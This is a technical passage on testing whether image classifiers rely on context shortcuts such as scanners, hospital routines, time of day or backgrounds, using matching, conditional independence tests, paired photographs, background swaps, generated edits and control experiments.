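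The context can affect an image classifier only through the pixels. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025) describes a procedure that scores each recorded attribute on its "utility", how much information it gives about the label, and its "detectability", how well a model can recover it from the image. In a collection of skin-lesion photographs, the height and width of the image files stood out, although they have nothing to do with skin. They can indicate which camera or clinic a picture came from.

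*Invisible Shortcuts* (2026) provides direct evidence that a stronger association makes a network more sensitive to the context. It trained the same type of network on three sets of 6.4 million web images, in which the association between the topic of a picture and its camera settings was 0.166, 0.255 or 0.396 on a scale from 0 to 1. The strongest association consistently produced the networks most sensitive to the camera settings, and the weakest tended to produce less sensitive ones. A high baseline still shows only that a shortcut was available during training, not that a particular classifier uses it.

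### Hip fractures and hospital routines

*Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (Badgeley, Zech and colleagues, 2019) combined a context baseline with a series of matched test sets. Its dataset contained 23,602 hip X-rays of 9,024 patients, taken between 2008 and 2016 at the Mount Sinai hospitals in New York. An algorithm used the radiologists' notes to label 779 of them as showing a fracture.

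They first trained models to predict 20 variables from the images. One was the fracture, five described the patient (age, sex, body mass index, pain and a recent fall), and 14 described the hospital's routine, including the scanner, the department, the urgency of the order, the date, and whether it was a weekday or a weekend. The models predicted all 20 better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner and 0.79 for whether the order was urgent. Hips do not look different at weekends, so the weekend model probably relied on things like the scanners in use, though its predictions may have been only slightly better than chance.

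The AUC for predicting fracture was 0.78 from the image with the network, 0.79 from the patient variables and 0.89 from the hospital variables. Adding the image to the hospital variables did not improve the prediction.

Badgeley and colleagues then checked whether the image model depended on these variables. They kept the 207 fracture images in the test set and looked for a similar non-fracture image to go with each one. To measure similarity they used Gower's distance, which can combine numbers and categories:

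d(a, b) = (1/k) Σ dⱼ(a, b),

where k is the number of variables. For a number such as age, dⱼ is the difference between the two patients divided by the range in the data. For a category such as the scanner, it is 0 if the two are the same and 1 if they differ. For example, suppose two patients are 80 and 71 years old, in a collection with an age range of 90 years. They have the same sex, different scanners, and both came on a weekday. Their distance is (0.1 + 0 + 1 + 0)/4 = 0.275. For each fracture image in turn, the researchers picked the closest non-fracture image that they had not used yet.

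| Test set | Images | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|---|
| Full test set | 5,970 | 0.78 |
| Non-fracture images chosen at random | 416 | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 405 | 0.76 |
| Matched on all patient variables | 416 | 0.67 |
| Matched on patient and hospital variables | 411 | 0.52 |

The last result has a 95% interval of 0.46 to 0.58, so it is compatible with guessing. The random subset shows that the smaller number of images did not cause the drop. Matching on age and sex alone would have suggested that the model was sound.

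Badgeley and colleagues conclude that the model detected fractures indirectly, through the associated variables. That is the most likely explanation for this model, but its design left it little chance to learn anything else. The training set had only 572 images with a fracture. The researchers shrank each X-ray to 299 × 299 pixels, passed it through a network pretrained on everyday photographs, and compressed the 2,048 features into the ten combinations that varied most between images. The only part they trained to detect fractures was a simple logistic regression on those ten numbers. The scanner was the best predictor of eight of the ten, so the compression favoured information about the scanner over information about thin fracture lines.

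The table also doesn't show how much of the loss is due to the weekday. The last step added all the hospital variables at once, and a mismatch on any one of them adds little to Gower's distance. With 15 variables, pairing a weekend image with a weekday image adds only 1/15. Even in the earlier step, when the researchers matched on symptoms, the odds of a fracture also became equal on the two most-used scanners, so part of the drop from 0.76 to 0.67 may be due to the scanners. To isolate the weekday's effect, they would need to compare two test sets that differ only in whether weekdays are balanced.

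The same team repeated the experiment on a hip-fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had built in Adelaide. Its AUC was 0.99 on both a random subset and the matched one. Gale's group had about twice as many training images, 12% of them with a fracture, and used one network to find the hip joint and another to examine it at 1,024 × 1,024 pixels. An accurate detector can therefore keep its score on a matched test set. But the Adelaide records contained fewer variables to match on, so this was an easier test than the one in New York.

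A model that relies on hospital routines can mislead doctors who already know about them. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image model's output with the patient variables as if the two were independent evidence, which gave an AUC of 0.84. A single model trained on both reached 0.86 because it could adjust for the overlap. The difference is small, but it comes from the same double counting that occurs when a model relies on the ink around suspicious moles.

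### What matching changes

Matching discards images, because the rarest combination of class and context limits how many can be kept from every other combination. Kattakinda and Feizi (2022), in *FOCUS*, used web searches to gather about 21,000 photographs of ten kinds of objects in common and uncommon settings, and paid workers to record the time of day. Their collection has 2,298 birds by day but only 45 at night, and 1,036 trucks by day but only 50 at night. A test set with equal numbers of every object by day and at night could therefore have at most 45 images for each of the 20 combinations of object and time, or 900 in total. If a classifier recognised 90% of the 45 night-time birds, the 95% interval would be about ±9 points, even if every photograph were independent.

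Weighting avoids discarding images. Wang and colleagues gave each image the weight

w(y, c) = P(Y = y) / P(Y = y | C = c),

where c is the context, in their case the risk predicted from earlier records. Rare combinations count for more and common ones for less, until the context no longer predicts the label. Suppose the pedestrian detector's developers have 1,000 weekday images, 600 of them with a pedestrian, and 1,000 weekend images, 200 of them with one. The weights are 0.67 for weekday pedestrians, 1.5 for empty weekday scenes, 2 for weekend pedestrians and 0.75 for empty weekend scenes. The weighted share of pedestrians is then 40% on both kinds of day. By contrast, a matched set with one empty scene for every pedestrian on each kind of day would have 1,200 images.

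Unequal weights also reduce precision. The 2,000 weighted images give about the same precision as 1,650 equally weighted ones, calculated as (Σw)²/Σw². The loss is much greater when some combination is very rare, because a few images then dominate the result.

A more serious objection is that matching can select harder images. When Wang and colleagues tested the network on X-rays matched on predicted risk, its AUC fell from 0.879 to 0.722 for pneumothorax and from 0.92 to 0.85 for pleural effusion. But the matching kept nearly all the X-rays with the disease and replaced the ordinary X-rays without it with those of high-risk patients, whose lungs may look abnormal for other reasons. The AUC for oedema (fluid in the lungs) was 0.90 among the quarter of patients with the lowest predicted risk and 0.81 among the quarter with the highest. With weighting, which doesn't restrict the X-rays without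 the disease to high-risk patients, the AUC fell for all 13 labels, but the fall was significant for only six. Wang and colleagues accept that they cannot tell how much of the drop comes from reliance on context rather than harder cases.

Developers who control the training can separate the two explanations by testing a second classifier on the same images, as with foggy days. They would train it on data in which context and label are unrelated. If its performance drops as much on the matched images as the original's does, those images are probably harder.

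Developers can make a small dependence easier to see by reversing the association in the test set instead of removing it. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (2026) compares results on the original test set, a balanced one, and an inverted one in which 95% of the images have combinations that were rare in training. Suppose a classifier is right for 95% of images with the usual combinations and 75% of the others. Its accuracy is 94% on a test set with 95% usual combinations, 85% on the balanced set and 76% on the inverted one. The drop is twice as large on the inverted set as on the balanced one, but the inverted set needs many more images of the rare combinations.

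Matching also doesn't control for unrecorded variables. If the developers match on weekday and scanner, but a different technician positions the patients at weekends, the images may still show signs of having been taken at a weekend. The Adelaide result therefore supports independence only from the variables that the team could match on.

Matching images on every recorded variable can also make a test misleading. Sinha and Raamana (2025), in *Indiscriminate adjustment for confounders is worse than you think*, argue that researchers often adjust for every available variable when training a model, and that whether this helps or harms depends on the data. The same applies to testing. If the developers matched images with and without pedestrians on the number of upright shadows, the images without pedestrians would mainly show posts and signs that look like people. A good detector would do badly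 on that test because the matching would have removed part of the evidence for a pedestrian.

### Tests of independence given the label

A class label takes only a few values, so a tester can examine each class separately, as in the permutation test above. It is harder to also hold a continuous variable fixed, such as the pedestrian's height in the earlier example of small children at weekends.

Shah and Peters (2018), in *The Hardness of Conditional Independence Testing and the Generalised Covariance Measure*, prove that no test can handle every such case. If a test gives a false positive at most 5% of the time for every continuous distribution in which the two variables are independent given the third, it also detects dependence at most 5% of the time for every distribution in which they are dependent. It therefore does no better than rejecting independence at random 5% of the time, however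 many images are used.

No two pedestrians have exactly the same height, so the tester has to compare people of similar height, such as those between 150 and 160 cm. If the people photographed at weekends are slightly shorter within that group, an effect of height will look like an effect of the day. Narrower groups reduce the problem but contain fewer people. The tester has to assume that nothing important changes within a group, and the theorem shows that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. The theorem does not apply if the variable held fixed takes only a few values, because the tester can run a separate test for each value and combine the results.

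Shah and Peters also propose a test with fairly mild assumptions. The tester uses one regression to predict the detector's score from height and another to predict the weekend tag from height. For each image, the tester multiplies the errors of the two predictions, then checks whether the average of these products is further from zero than chance would explain. The test is valid if both regressions are accurate enough. It can miss effects that cancel out, for example if weekends raise the scores of tall people and lower those of short people by the same amount.

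Spisak (2022), in *Statistical quantification of confounding bias in machine learning models*, developed a permutation test for finished models, which he calls the partial confounder test. It tests whether Ŷ ⊥ Z | Y and requires assumptions about how the context depends on the label, but none about the model's outputs. A computer shuffles the context values among the images by swapping pairs of them, in such a way that the association between context and label survives. The odds of a swap between images i and j are

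[P(zⱼ | yᵢ) × P(zᵢ | yⱼ)] / [P(zᵢ | yᵢ) × P(zⱼ | yⱼ)].

Suppose image i is a weekday pedestrian and image j is an empty weekend scene. With the figures used earlier, 75% of pedestrian images come from weekdays, as do a third of empty ones. The odds of swapping their tags are (0.25 × 0.33)/(0.75 × 0.67), or 1 to 6, so the computer usually doesn't swap them. For two pedestrian images, the odds are always even. After many swaps, the shuffled tags are still related to the label but are otherwise unrelated to the outputs. The p-value is the share of shuffles in which the shuffled tags explain the outputs at least as well as the real tags do.

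In Spisak's simulations with 1,000 cases, the test nearly always detected a context variable that accounted for about 4% of the variance in the outputs. With 100 cases, the variable had to account for about 12% of the variance for the test to detect it 75 to 98% of the time. The false positive rate stayed near 5% unless the data were extremely far from normally distributed.

He then applied it to a model that predicted intelligence scores from brain scans of 999 people. The period in which a person was scanned explained 3.2% of the variance in the actual scores but 7.1% of the variance in the predictions, and the test rejected independence with p < 0.0001. The scores may have been related to the date because different kinds of people volunteered as the project became better known. When Spisak removed the effect of the scanning period from the brain data, the test no longer found a bias and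 the predictions improved slightly. The model predicted a number from brain activity rather than a class from a picture, but it is a real example of a model that depended on the date of collection.

Researchers still use the partial test. *Can we predict sleep health based on brain features*, for example, uses it together with a related test that Spisak calls the full confounder test. The null hypothesis of the full test is that the context explains everything the model gets right. A low p-value in the full test is therefore a good result, because it indicates that the model uses something besides the context, whereas a low p-value in the partial test is evidence of bias.

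The swaps treat every image as a separate case, so running the partial test on 10,000 images from two weeks would give far too small a p-value for a weekend effect. The permutation test on whole days is safer for detecting one. Showing that the classifier doesn't depend on time requires an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance, because a high p-value from either test does not show this.

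Any such method is also worth trying on data with no dependence. *SHORTKIT-ML* (Cajas, Marzullo and colleagues, 2026) combines more than 20 methods of looking for shortcuts in medical images, most of which examine a network's embeddings. On artificial data without a shortcut, three of the methods gave a false positive every time. On a collection of real chest X-rays, 6 to 8 of 13 methods indicated that the embeddings contained the patient's sex, but this fell to 3 to 5 of 10 when the three that gave false positives were excluded.

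### Changing how much a network encodes

A difference within a class may be due to a shortcut or to harder images, and neither a probe nor an independence test can tell the two apart. To address this problem, Brown, Tomasev and colleagues trained many versions of the same classifier (*Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, 2022). They studied the patient's age, but the method could also be used for the hour of the day.

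Researchers gave a chest X-ray network a second output, which predicts the patient's age from the same internal features as the diagnosis. During training, they varied how strongly the age task affected those features, using positive settings to make the network encode more information about age and negative settings to make it encode less. They trained 125 networks, five from different random starts at each of 25 settings. For each one, they measured how well a probe could recover the age and how much the hit and false-alarm rates changed with age. If the rates change more in networks that encode more age information, the classifier is probably using age.

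For pleural effusion, the rank correlation between the probe's error and the unevenness of the rates was −0.22 (p = 0.016). The sign is negative because a smaller error means the network encodes more about age. Brown and colleagues then dropped training images until patients with an effusion were on average 11 years older than those without, and the correlation strengthened to −0.67. When they balanced the ages instead, they found no significant correlation.

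These networks are also the best evidence that encoding a variable is different from using it. Among networks whose probes estimated age with an error of about nine years, the rates differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age for those trained on balanced data and 47% for those trained on the biased data.

The team also tested a skin-disease classifier on acne. Patients with acne were on average 18.6 years younger than the others, the network encoded age strongly, and it missed more acne in older patients. But the correlation was only −0.18 (p = 0.07), so Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is probably not the main reason. Acne may look different in older people, or there may have been too few examples of it. The low correlation is weaker evidence against a shortcut than it sounds, because −0.18 is very close to the −0.22 that they took as a sign of a shortcut in the chest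 X-rays.

The developers of the pedestrian detector would apply this to the time of day by adding an output that predicts the hour. If the detector missed more people at night regardless of how much information about the hour it encoded, they would have reason to suspect the darkness and could try better lighting. The method requires the training data and dozens of training runs, and it tests a way of training rather than one finished classifier. It also fails if the settings barely change how much the network encodes, which could easily happen with the weekday because it may leave only faint traces in the images.

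### Reporting the result

Tests on recorded images involve many choices, such as which variables to match on and how close a match has to be, and a developer who tries several versions can report the most flattering one. Kafee Hernashki and Chatterjee compared four methods on brain scans under 15,552 defensible combinations of such choices. The choice of method explained at least 95% of the variation in the AUC of individual points, but only 14% of the variation in the share of tumours found, where the definitions of a tumour and of a hit mattered more.

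They also cite a survey by Christodoulou and colleagues of image-segmentation papers from a large 2023 medical imaging conference. More than half of the papers did not assess how much their results varied, and only one gave confidence intervals.

A report on a weekday or hour test should give the number of images and separate days for each combination of class and weekday or hour, because a dataset of 10,000 images may have only 45 in one combination. It should also list the variables used for matching, show how similar the two groups were after matching, and give the score before and after, with an interval for each. Developers should decide how to match before they see the matched results, then repeat the test with a looser and a stricter match. If the AUC falls from 0.95 to 0.80 under one reasonable match but stays at 0.94 under another, the report should include both results.

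## Testing by changing the context and keeping the object

If a pedestrian detector misses more people in the evening, recorded images may not show whether the cause is the evening itself or the people who are out then. Evening pedestrians might wear darker coats, and developers can't compare people in similar coats if nobody recorded what they wore. In an experiment, developers can photograph the same person in the same coat at the same spot, once earlier in the day and once in the evening. The coat then can't explain a difference in the output, even if nobody thought of it.

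In such an experiment, the tester chooses the context instead of taking whatever the camera recorded. This directly tests counterfactual invariance (the output for a scene stays the same when only the context changes) for the scenes and contexts that the tester tries. It also works where the recorded data are aliased. For example, the army in the tank story could have photographed the same views with and without a tank, both under cloud and in sunshine.

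Volunteers standing on chalk marks are not a representative sample of pedestrians, though. The experiment can show that evening light changes the classifier's output, but developers still need the recorded images to estimate how often this matters in use, because that depends on the real mix of scenes.

### The same scene at two hours

The simplest design uses a fixed camera that photographs each scene once in the morning and once in the evening. Empty scenes need no preparation. The others need objects that stay put, such as parked bicycles, or volunteers who return to the same spot in the same clothes. In a laboratory, the tester can photograph the same specimens again on another day. Dietterich's group could have done this with their insects to see whether the outputs changed with the bubbles.

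Suppose the tester photographs 500 scenes at both hours, and the detector gives these outputs:

| | Evening: "yes" | Evening: "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Morning: "yes" | 225 | 10 |
| Morning: "no" | 40 | 225 |

The output changes for 50 of the 500 scenes, so the flip rate is 10%. The share of "yes" outputs rises from 47% to 53%, a net shift of 6 points. If the hour had no systematic effect, each of the 50 flips would be equally likely to go in either direction. McNemar's test checks this using only the scenes that flipped. With b flips from "no" to "yes" and c flips from "yes" to "no", the statistic is

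(b − c)² / (b + c) = (40 − 10)² / 50 = 18.

Chance alone gives a value above 3.84 about 5% of the time, and a value of 18 or more about once in 45,000 tests. With only a few flips, it is better to calculate the exact probability, as for a series of coin tosses.

Pairing makes the test much more sensitive. If the 47% and 53% came from two separate sets of 500 scenes, the difference would have a standard error of 3.2 points and would not be significant (p = 0.06). With pairs, the standard error is 1.4 points, because differences between scenes cancel out.

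McNemar's test detects only a net shift. With 25 flips in each direction, the flip rate is still 10% but the statistic is 0. The tester should therefore report the flip rate as well, and make a separate table for each class. If the 25 flips from "no" to "yes" are all in empty scenes, and the 25 from "yes" to "no" are all in scenes with a pedestrian, the detector gives more false alarms in the evening and also misses more pedestrians. The statistic is then 25²/25 = 25 for each class, although it is 0 for the two classes combined.

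The test treats the scenes as independent, but they are not if the tester took all the pictures on one day, because a single wet evening could cause all 50 flips. Spreading the scenes over 20 days, with 25 on each, allows a permutation test that swaps the morning and evening tags for whole days. It also helps to take the evening picture first on half of the occasions and the morning picture the next day. Otherwise the evening picture always comes second, and a smear that appeared on the lens between the two pictures could be mistaken for an effect of the time of day.

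Indoors, a tester can control the light completely. *What can we learn about CNNs from a large scale controlled object dataset?* (2015) describes a collection of more than 20 million images, most of them of objects on a turntable. Each object was photographed from 11 cameras, at 8 rotations, under 5 lighting conditions and with 3 focus settings, which gives 1,320 images per background. These form 264 groups of five images that differ only in the lighting. Since every lighting condition occurs with every camera, rotation and focus setting, none of these variables is confounded with another. But changing the lamps is only a rough substitute for changing the time of day, because lamps don't reproduce a low sun, a wet street or evening traffic.

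### Flips between nearly identical frames

Some outputs flip even when the hour stays the same, because a slight camera movement or sensor noise can push a score across the threshold for "yes" if it was already close. The tester therefore has to measure how often the output flips between two pictures taken moments apart, and compare the flip rate between morning and evening pictures with this baseline.

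Shankar, Dave and colleagues (2021) studied such flips in video in *Do Image Classifiers Generalize Across Time?* They collected 57,897 frames in 3,139 groups, each containing one main frame and similar frames from just before and after it. Four people compared the nearby frames with the main ones and discarded about a fifth of the pairs, for example because the object had moved too much. The researchers then measured how much classifiers' accuracy fell when a mistake on any frame in a group counted as a mistake for the whole group, compared with their accuracy on the main frames alone. The median drop was 16 points on one of their two datasets and 10 on the other, although all the frames in a group came from within about 0.3 seconds of the main one.

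These drops reflect the worst frame in each group of similar frames, typically about 20, so they are not flip rates for single pairs. If each frame had an independent 1% chance of an error, 18% of groups would contain at least one error. In *Using Videos to Evaluate Image Model Robustness*, Gu, Yang and colleagues (2019) used a measure closer to a flip rate. They checked how often a classifier that was right about one frame was also right about a single neighbouring frame. Shankar and colleagues put the loss in that study at about 3% for the best classifiers, with frames up to 0.3 seconds apart. Gu and colleagues did not have anyone check the frames, so real changes in the scene may account for some of the loss.

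More accurate classifiers were generally steadier in the tests by Gu and colleagues, and all these networks date from 2019 or earlier. The results therefore show that a baseline is necessary, but don't give its value for a current classifier. The tester can measure it by taking a second morning picture of each scene one second after the first. Suppose the output flips between the two morning pictures for 15 of the 500 scenes (3%), and between morning and evening for 50. If 5 scenes flip in both comparisons, 45 flip only between morning and evening and 10 only between the two morning pictures. McNemar's statistic for this difference is 35²/55 ≈ 22, so flicker alone is very unlikely to explain the flips between morning and evening.

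The baseline matters most when the flips cancel out. With 25 flips each way and a baseline of 10%, there is no sign that the hour matters. If the baseline is instead 3%, the hour probably changes the output in one direction for some scenes and in the opposite direction for others. McNemar's test on the morning and evening outputs cannot detect this. A second evening picture is also useful because cameras produce more noise in poor light, so the output may vary more between frames. Taking ten frames at each hour and averaging the scores removes much of this variation.

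### Random order and controlled variation

Some objects, such as a fish about to be sold, can't be photographed twice in the same state. The tester can instead toss a coin for each fish to decide whether to photograph it in the morning or the evening. Any difference between the two groups beyond chance is then due to the hour, because the coin toss is unrelated to anything else about the fish. This requires more fish than a paired test, since differences between individual fish no longer cancel out.

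Randomising the order also keeps the class from being confounded with the day, as Dietterich advised. Model and Shamir (2015), in *Comparison of dataset bias in object recognition benchmarks*, give the same advice, and recommend using one photographer for everything or assigning photographers at random. They also suggest leaving the camera and tripod untouched until the work is finished, and taking the training and test images in completely separate sessions. As with the EEG recordings, separate sessions may not help if the classes come in the same order both times.

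Another approach is to build a test set that deliberately varies the circumstances. The best-known example is ObjectNet, which Barbu and colleagues released in 2019 to test recognition of everyday objects in varied positions and surroundings. According to *Complementary datasets to COCO for object detection* (2022), it contains 50,000 images in 313 categories, 113 of which also occur in ImageNet. Leading classifiers of the time did about 40–45% worse on ObjectNet than on ImageNet. Its licence forbids using it to tune a model. Once a classifier has trained on a test set of unusual combinations, that set no longer tests it fairly.

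ObjectNet's objects and scenes differ from ImageNet's in many ways at once, so the drop on ObjectNet is not the effect of any single variable. *ObjectNet Dataset* (2020) also criticises Barbu and colleagues for running the classifiers on cluttered scenes with several objects instead of on only the part of the picture that shows the relevant object. A classifier that outputs "table" for a teapot on a table may have recognised the table correctly. To test for the effect of the hour, the developers need a set in which the hour varies while the objects and places stay the same. For example, they could use 25 images of each class at each of four hours at each of five crossings, which makes 1,000 images for two classes.

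*A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) describes a test in which each picture showed a computer model of an object, without any background, either in its usual position or rotated. Only the rotation could therefore cause a difference in accuracy between the two positions.

The researchers had chosen half of the images because one network failed on them, which could make networks in general look worse than people. So they analysed the other half separately, and reached the same conclusions. On that half, people were right nearly 100% of the time, while the best network that worked from images alone reached 82%. A tester would create a similar bias by picking scenes because the detector failed on them in the evening. Some of those failures will be flicker, so the flip rate will be too high. The tester should choose the scenes before running the detector.

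### Exchanged backgrounds

A tester can also cut an object out of one picture and paste it into another. Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020), in *Noise or Signal*, did this with ImageNet images, which they grouped into nine broad classes such as dog, bird and vehicle, with 450 test images each. They made one version of the test set with backgrounds from other images of the same class, and another with backgrounds from images of a random class, which gave no information about the label.

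Both versions contain rough edges and other traces of the cutting and pasting. The difference in accuracy between them is therefore a better measure of reliance on the background than the drop from the original images. The table gives the results for two networks of the same type, ResNet-50:

| Test images | Pretrained on all of ImageNet | Trained only on the nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
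| New background, same class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| New background, random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Difference between the last two | 6.0 points | 14.3 points |

The two networks are almost equally accurate on the original images, but one relies on the background more than twice as much as the other. Without the same-class version, a tester would have compared 96.2% with 76.3% and attributed the whole 20-point drop to the background, although accuracy fell by 14 points even when the new background came from the right class. Across all the networks, the difference was 6 to 14 points for those pretrained on ImageNet and 13 to 22 for those trained on the nine classes.

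Xiao and colleagues also searched for the most misleading backgrounds, and for 87.5% of the objects they found at least one that made the classifier output the background's class. This is a worst-case figure, so it is weak evidence of how often an ordinary change of background would mislead a classifier.

Swapping backgrounds works better for testing dependence on the day of the week than on the time of day. The developers could cut pedestrians out of Tuesday pictures and paste them into Sunday pictures taken in similar light and, as a control, into other Tuesday pictures. If they pasted a pedestrian from noon into an evening street, the person would still have midday lighting, and the detector might react to the mismatch.

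### Generated edits

Image generators can change the light on the object along with the rest of the scene. *LANCE* (Prabhu, Yenamandra and colleagues, 2023) automates this kind of test. One model writes a caption for a test image, and a language model changes one element of it, such as the background or an adjective. An image generator then edits the image to match the new caption while keeping the rest as similar as possible. Some background edits change the weather, for example by adding a thunderstorm.

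They tried this on 15 ImageNet classes for which classifiers are known to rely on context. A ResNet-50's accuracy fell from 79.86% on the original images to 74.01% on the edited ones, and three other networks lost between 4.2 and 8.0 points. As a control, they passed the original images through the generator without changing the captions. Accuracy on these reconstructions was again 79.86%, so the generator's processing alone did not cause the drop.

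But the reconstructions can't show whether an edit changed the object. The researchers asked 15 people to rate a sample of 50 edited images, and the original label was still plausible in 95% of cases. If the label no longer fits 5% of the edited images, the accuracy of even a classifier that recognised everything correctly could fall by up to 5 points, which is nearly the whole drop for the ResNet-50. In one image labelled "space bar", the edit turned a typewriter into a stapler.

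The reported drop is also a difference between two averages, not a flip rate. The method makes several edits of each image and discards those that fail its quality checks, so some images may count more than others in the edited set. Comparing each edit with its own original would avoid this.

Individual edits can still suggest what to test next. Georgia Tech's *Stress Test Method Detects When Object Recognition Models are Using Shortcuts* (2023) reports that some classifiers did worse at recognising seat belts when the edit moved the belts from a car to a bus. For a time-of-day test, the tester would change "at noon" to "at night" in the caption. The generator might then also light the windows, empty the pavement or put the pedestrian in a coat, because these details are common in the night scenes among its training pictures. When Prabhu and colleagues changed "woman" to "lifeguard", the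 generator also altered the person's apparent gender.

*Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (Bender, Delzer and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that alters a picture until the classifier's output changes. A "teacher", either a person or another model, then judges whether the alteration changed the feature that defines the class. If it did not, the classifier must have responded to something else. The researchers add these pictures to the training set with their correct labels and retrain the classifier.

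In one experiment, researchers pasted a copyright tag into the corner of photographs of faces and made it more visible in one class, so that the tag and smiling had a correlation of 0.96. The generator initially switched the classifier's output between "serious" and "smiling" by altering the tag. After the classifier was retrained, the generator altered the mouth instead, and average accuracy over the four combinations of smile and tag rose from 51.3% to 79.6%. A date printed at the edge of a photograph could act as a similar shortcut.

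The results depend heavily on the choice of generator. On artificial pictures of a square, where the brightness of the background was correlated with that of the square, retraining with the researchers' preferred generator raised the accuracy from 51.1% to 94.5%. With two other generators, it stayed at 51.1%. The classifier relied on the background in every case, so a tester who used either of those two might have wrongly concluded that it didn't. Most of these experiments also used a teacher trained on data without the shortcut, which developers with only biased data would not have. A person can replace the teacher, but judging thousands of pictures takes a long time.

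### Sending the same file again

The designs so far change the pixels, but testing whether the output depends on a file's metadata or submission time requires keeping the pixels fixed. For example, the tester could choose 200 photographs and make three copies of each, one with its original timestamp, one with the timestamp moved by twelve hours and three days, and one with no timestamp. The tester would then submit all 600 files in random order every morning and evening for two weeks, for a total of 16,800 submissions.

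If copies of the same photograph get different scores within one batch, the software uses the timestamp. If the same copy gets different scores in different batches, something about the service has changed, such as the model's weights or the hardware. The tester should also send some files twice in a row to see how much the scores vary through rounding alone. Changes in the score are worth recording even if the class stays the same, because a small shift could change the class of other images closer to the threshold.

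Some programs recompress a picture when they save it with new metadata, which changes the pixels, so the tester should check that the three copies have identical pixel values. A service may also reuse its stored result when it receives the same file again. To avoid this, the tester can add a second set of files in which one pixel changes slightly from one batch to the next.

The number of days matters more than the number of files, because a change in the service would probably affect many files together. If nothing changes on any of 14 randomly chosen days, up to 19% of days could still be different, by the same formula as for failing days. Even finding no changes doesn't show that the classifier ignores the time of day in new photographs, since the light in these files is always the same.

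A timestamp printed in the picture needs a separate test. The tester can replace a strip that reads 08:00 with one from a picture taken at 20:00. As with the exchanged backgrounds, the control is to replace the original strip with one from a different picture taken at 08:00.

### Negative and positive controls

A negative control is a test in which a classifier that relies only on the object should do no better than chance. Model and Shamir cut a 20 × 20 pixel square from the bottom right corner of each image in NEC Animals, a collection of 60 objects photographed against a uniform background. The squares contained no part of the object and looked alike. A classifier trained on them identified the object 33.7% of the time, compared with 1.7% by chance. With 200 × 200 pixel squares, accuracy rose to 45.5%.

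They suggest that all the pictures of an object may come from one session, and that a slight change in the room's light or the camera sensor's temperature can identify that session. In another collection, COIL-100, they reached 70.6% accuracy with squares from the centre of the image, compared with 1% by chance. That is weaker evidence of a shortcut, because those squares show part of the object and may reveal its colour or texture.

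These experiments test a collection of images. To test a finished classifier, the developers have to give it pictures without the object and check whether its outputs still correlate with the missing object's class. They also have to remove the object without leaving a clue. Covering it with a black rectangle, for example, leaves its size and shape visible. When Xiao and colleagues trained a network on objects without backgrounds and tested it on backgrounds with the object blacked out or covered over, it was right about 23% of the time, compared with 11% by chance. They also avoided filling the gap with an image generator, because a generator might have learned to put an insect on a flower.

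With a fixed camera, it is easier to use frames recorded when the object is absent. The developers can take frames from a few seconds before a pedestrian comes into view and compare their scores with those of other empty frames. A detector that relies only on the pedestrian should give both groups similar scores. If the frames from just before a pedestrian arrives score higher, the detector may be using something that accompanies pedestrians, such as a green light at the crossing.

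A positive control checks that the method can detect a dependence. The developers deliberately train a second detector to use the hour, for example by giving it only morning pictures with pedestrians and only evening pictures without them. They then run the same test on it with the same scenes. If this detector's flip rate is no higher than the baseline, a good result for the real detector is not evidence that it ignores the hour. In a similar control for backgrounds, Xiao and colleagues trained networks on pictures with the objects removed, and these networks still classified about 40–50% of images correctly.

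A detector trained on completely aliased data is easy to detect, so developers can learn more by also training several with weaker associations. For example, 95% of the pedestrian pictures might come from the morning in one training set, 80% in another and 60% in a third, with the reverse shares for the empty pictures. If the test detects the first two dependences but not the third, the developers know roughly how strong a dependence it can miss. They should also include a detector trained with 50% of each kind of picture from the morning, which should show no more dependence than the light itself causes.

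### When the change affects the object or the evidence

A changed prediction is evidence of a shortcut only if changing the context left the object recognisable and added nothing else that could mislead the classifier. For generated edits, the tester can show people the original and edited objects side by side, without their backgrounds, and ask whether they are the same object in the same position. Comparing pixels isn't enough when the edit changes the time of day, because the light on the object should change too.

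Editing artefacts can也 flip the classifier's output, so the test needs a control that goes through the same editing process. Reconstructing an image without editing it is a weak control, because a large edit may leave more traces than no edit. A better control is to change one noon scene into another with different clouds, and compare the flip rate with that of a change from noon to evening. The developers can also take real evening pictures of some of the scenes. If the output flips for 10 of these scenes in the real pictures and for 8 of the same 10 in the generated ones, with few other flips, the edits are a reasonable substitute. If the two sets of flips hardly overlap, the generated pictures are testing something other than the effect of evening.

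Real photographs have no such artefacts, but darkness can hide the object. The tester can check for this by showing people the same image files, as in the experiment with rotated objects. Suppose people find 98% of the pedestrians in the morning pictures and 97% in the evening ones, while the detector's hit rate falls from 95% to 80%. Then the evening pictures still contain enough evidence to find nearly all the pedestrians, and the detector fails to use it. If people also find only 80% in the evening, much of the evidence is probably missing. The tester should also show people the pedestrians without the surroundings, because people too use context to guess what a dark shape is.

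Darkness can hide a pedestrian from the detector, but that doesn't explain false detections in an empty street. If most of the flips from "no" to "yes" in the evening come from empty scenes, the detector must be reacting to something in the evening images, such as noise, reflections or shadows.

The tester can also change the pedestrian's visibility without changing the hour, by shining a lamp on the volunteer in half of the pictures taken at each time of day. Suppose the lamp makes no difference in the morning but raises the evening hit rate from 80% to 94%. Poor visibility then accounts for most of the 15-point loss, and better street lighting would help. If the lamp raises the evening rate only to 82%, even though the volunteer is now easy to see, the detector is probably responding to the evening surroundings, and the developers should look for the cause in its training images.

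## Looking for context variables nobody has named

The tests so far cover only variables that somebody has thought of. Even after the developers of the pedestrian detector test it for the hour, the weekday and the weather, its output may still depend on the green light at the crossing or on a scratch that appeared on the lens in March. Dietterich's group would not have listed bubbles as a variable to match. A search for unnamed variables starts from the classifier or the images rather than from a list, and produces candidates that the developers can then name and test.

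### Heatmaps and other explanations

Branwen expects the usual diagnostics, including heatmaps, to expose a network that detects only brightness. A saliency map did reveal the bubbles in Dietterich's photographs, but bubbles are in a particular place and brightness is everywhere. Suppose a classifier's score for "tank" depends only on the average of the N pixel values xᵢ:

s = (w/N) Σ xᵢ.

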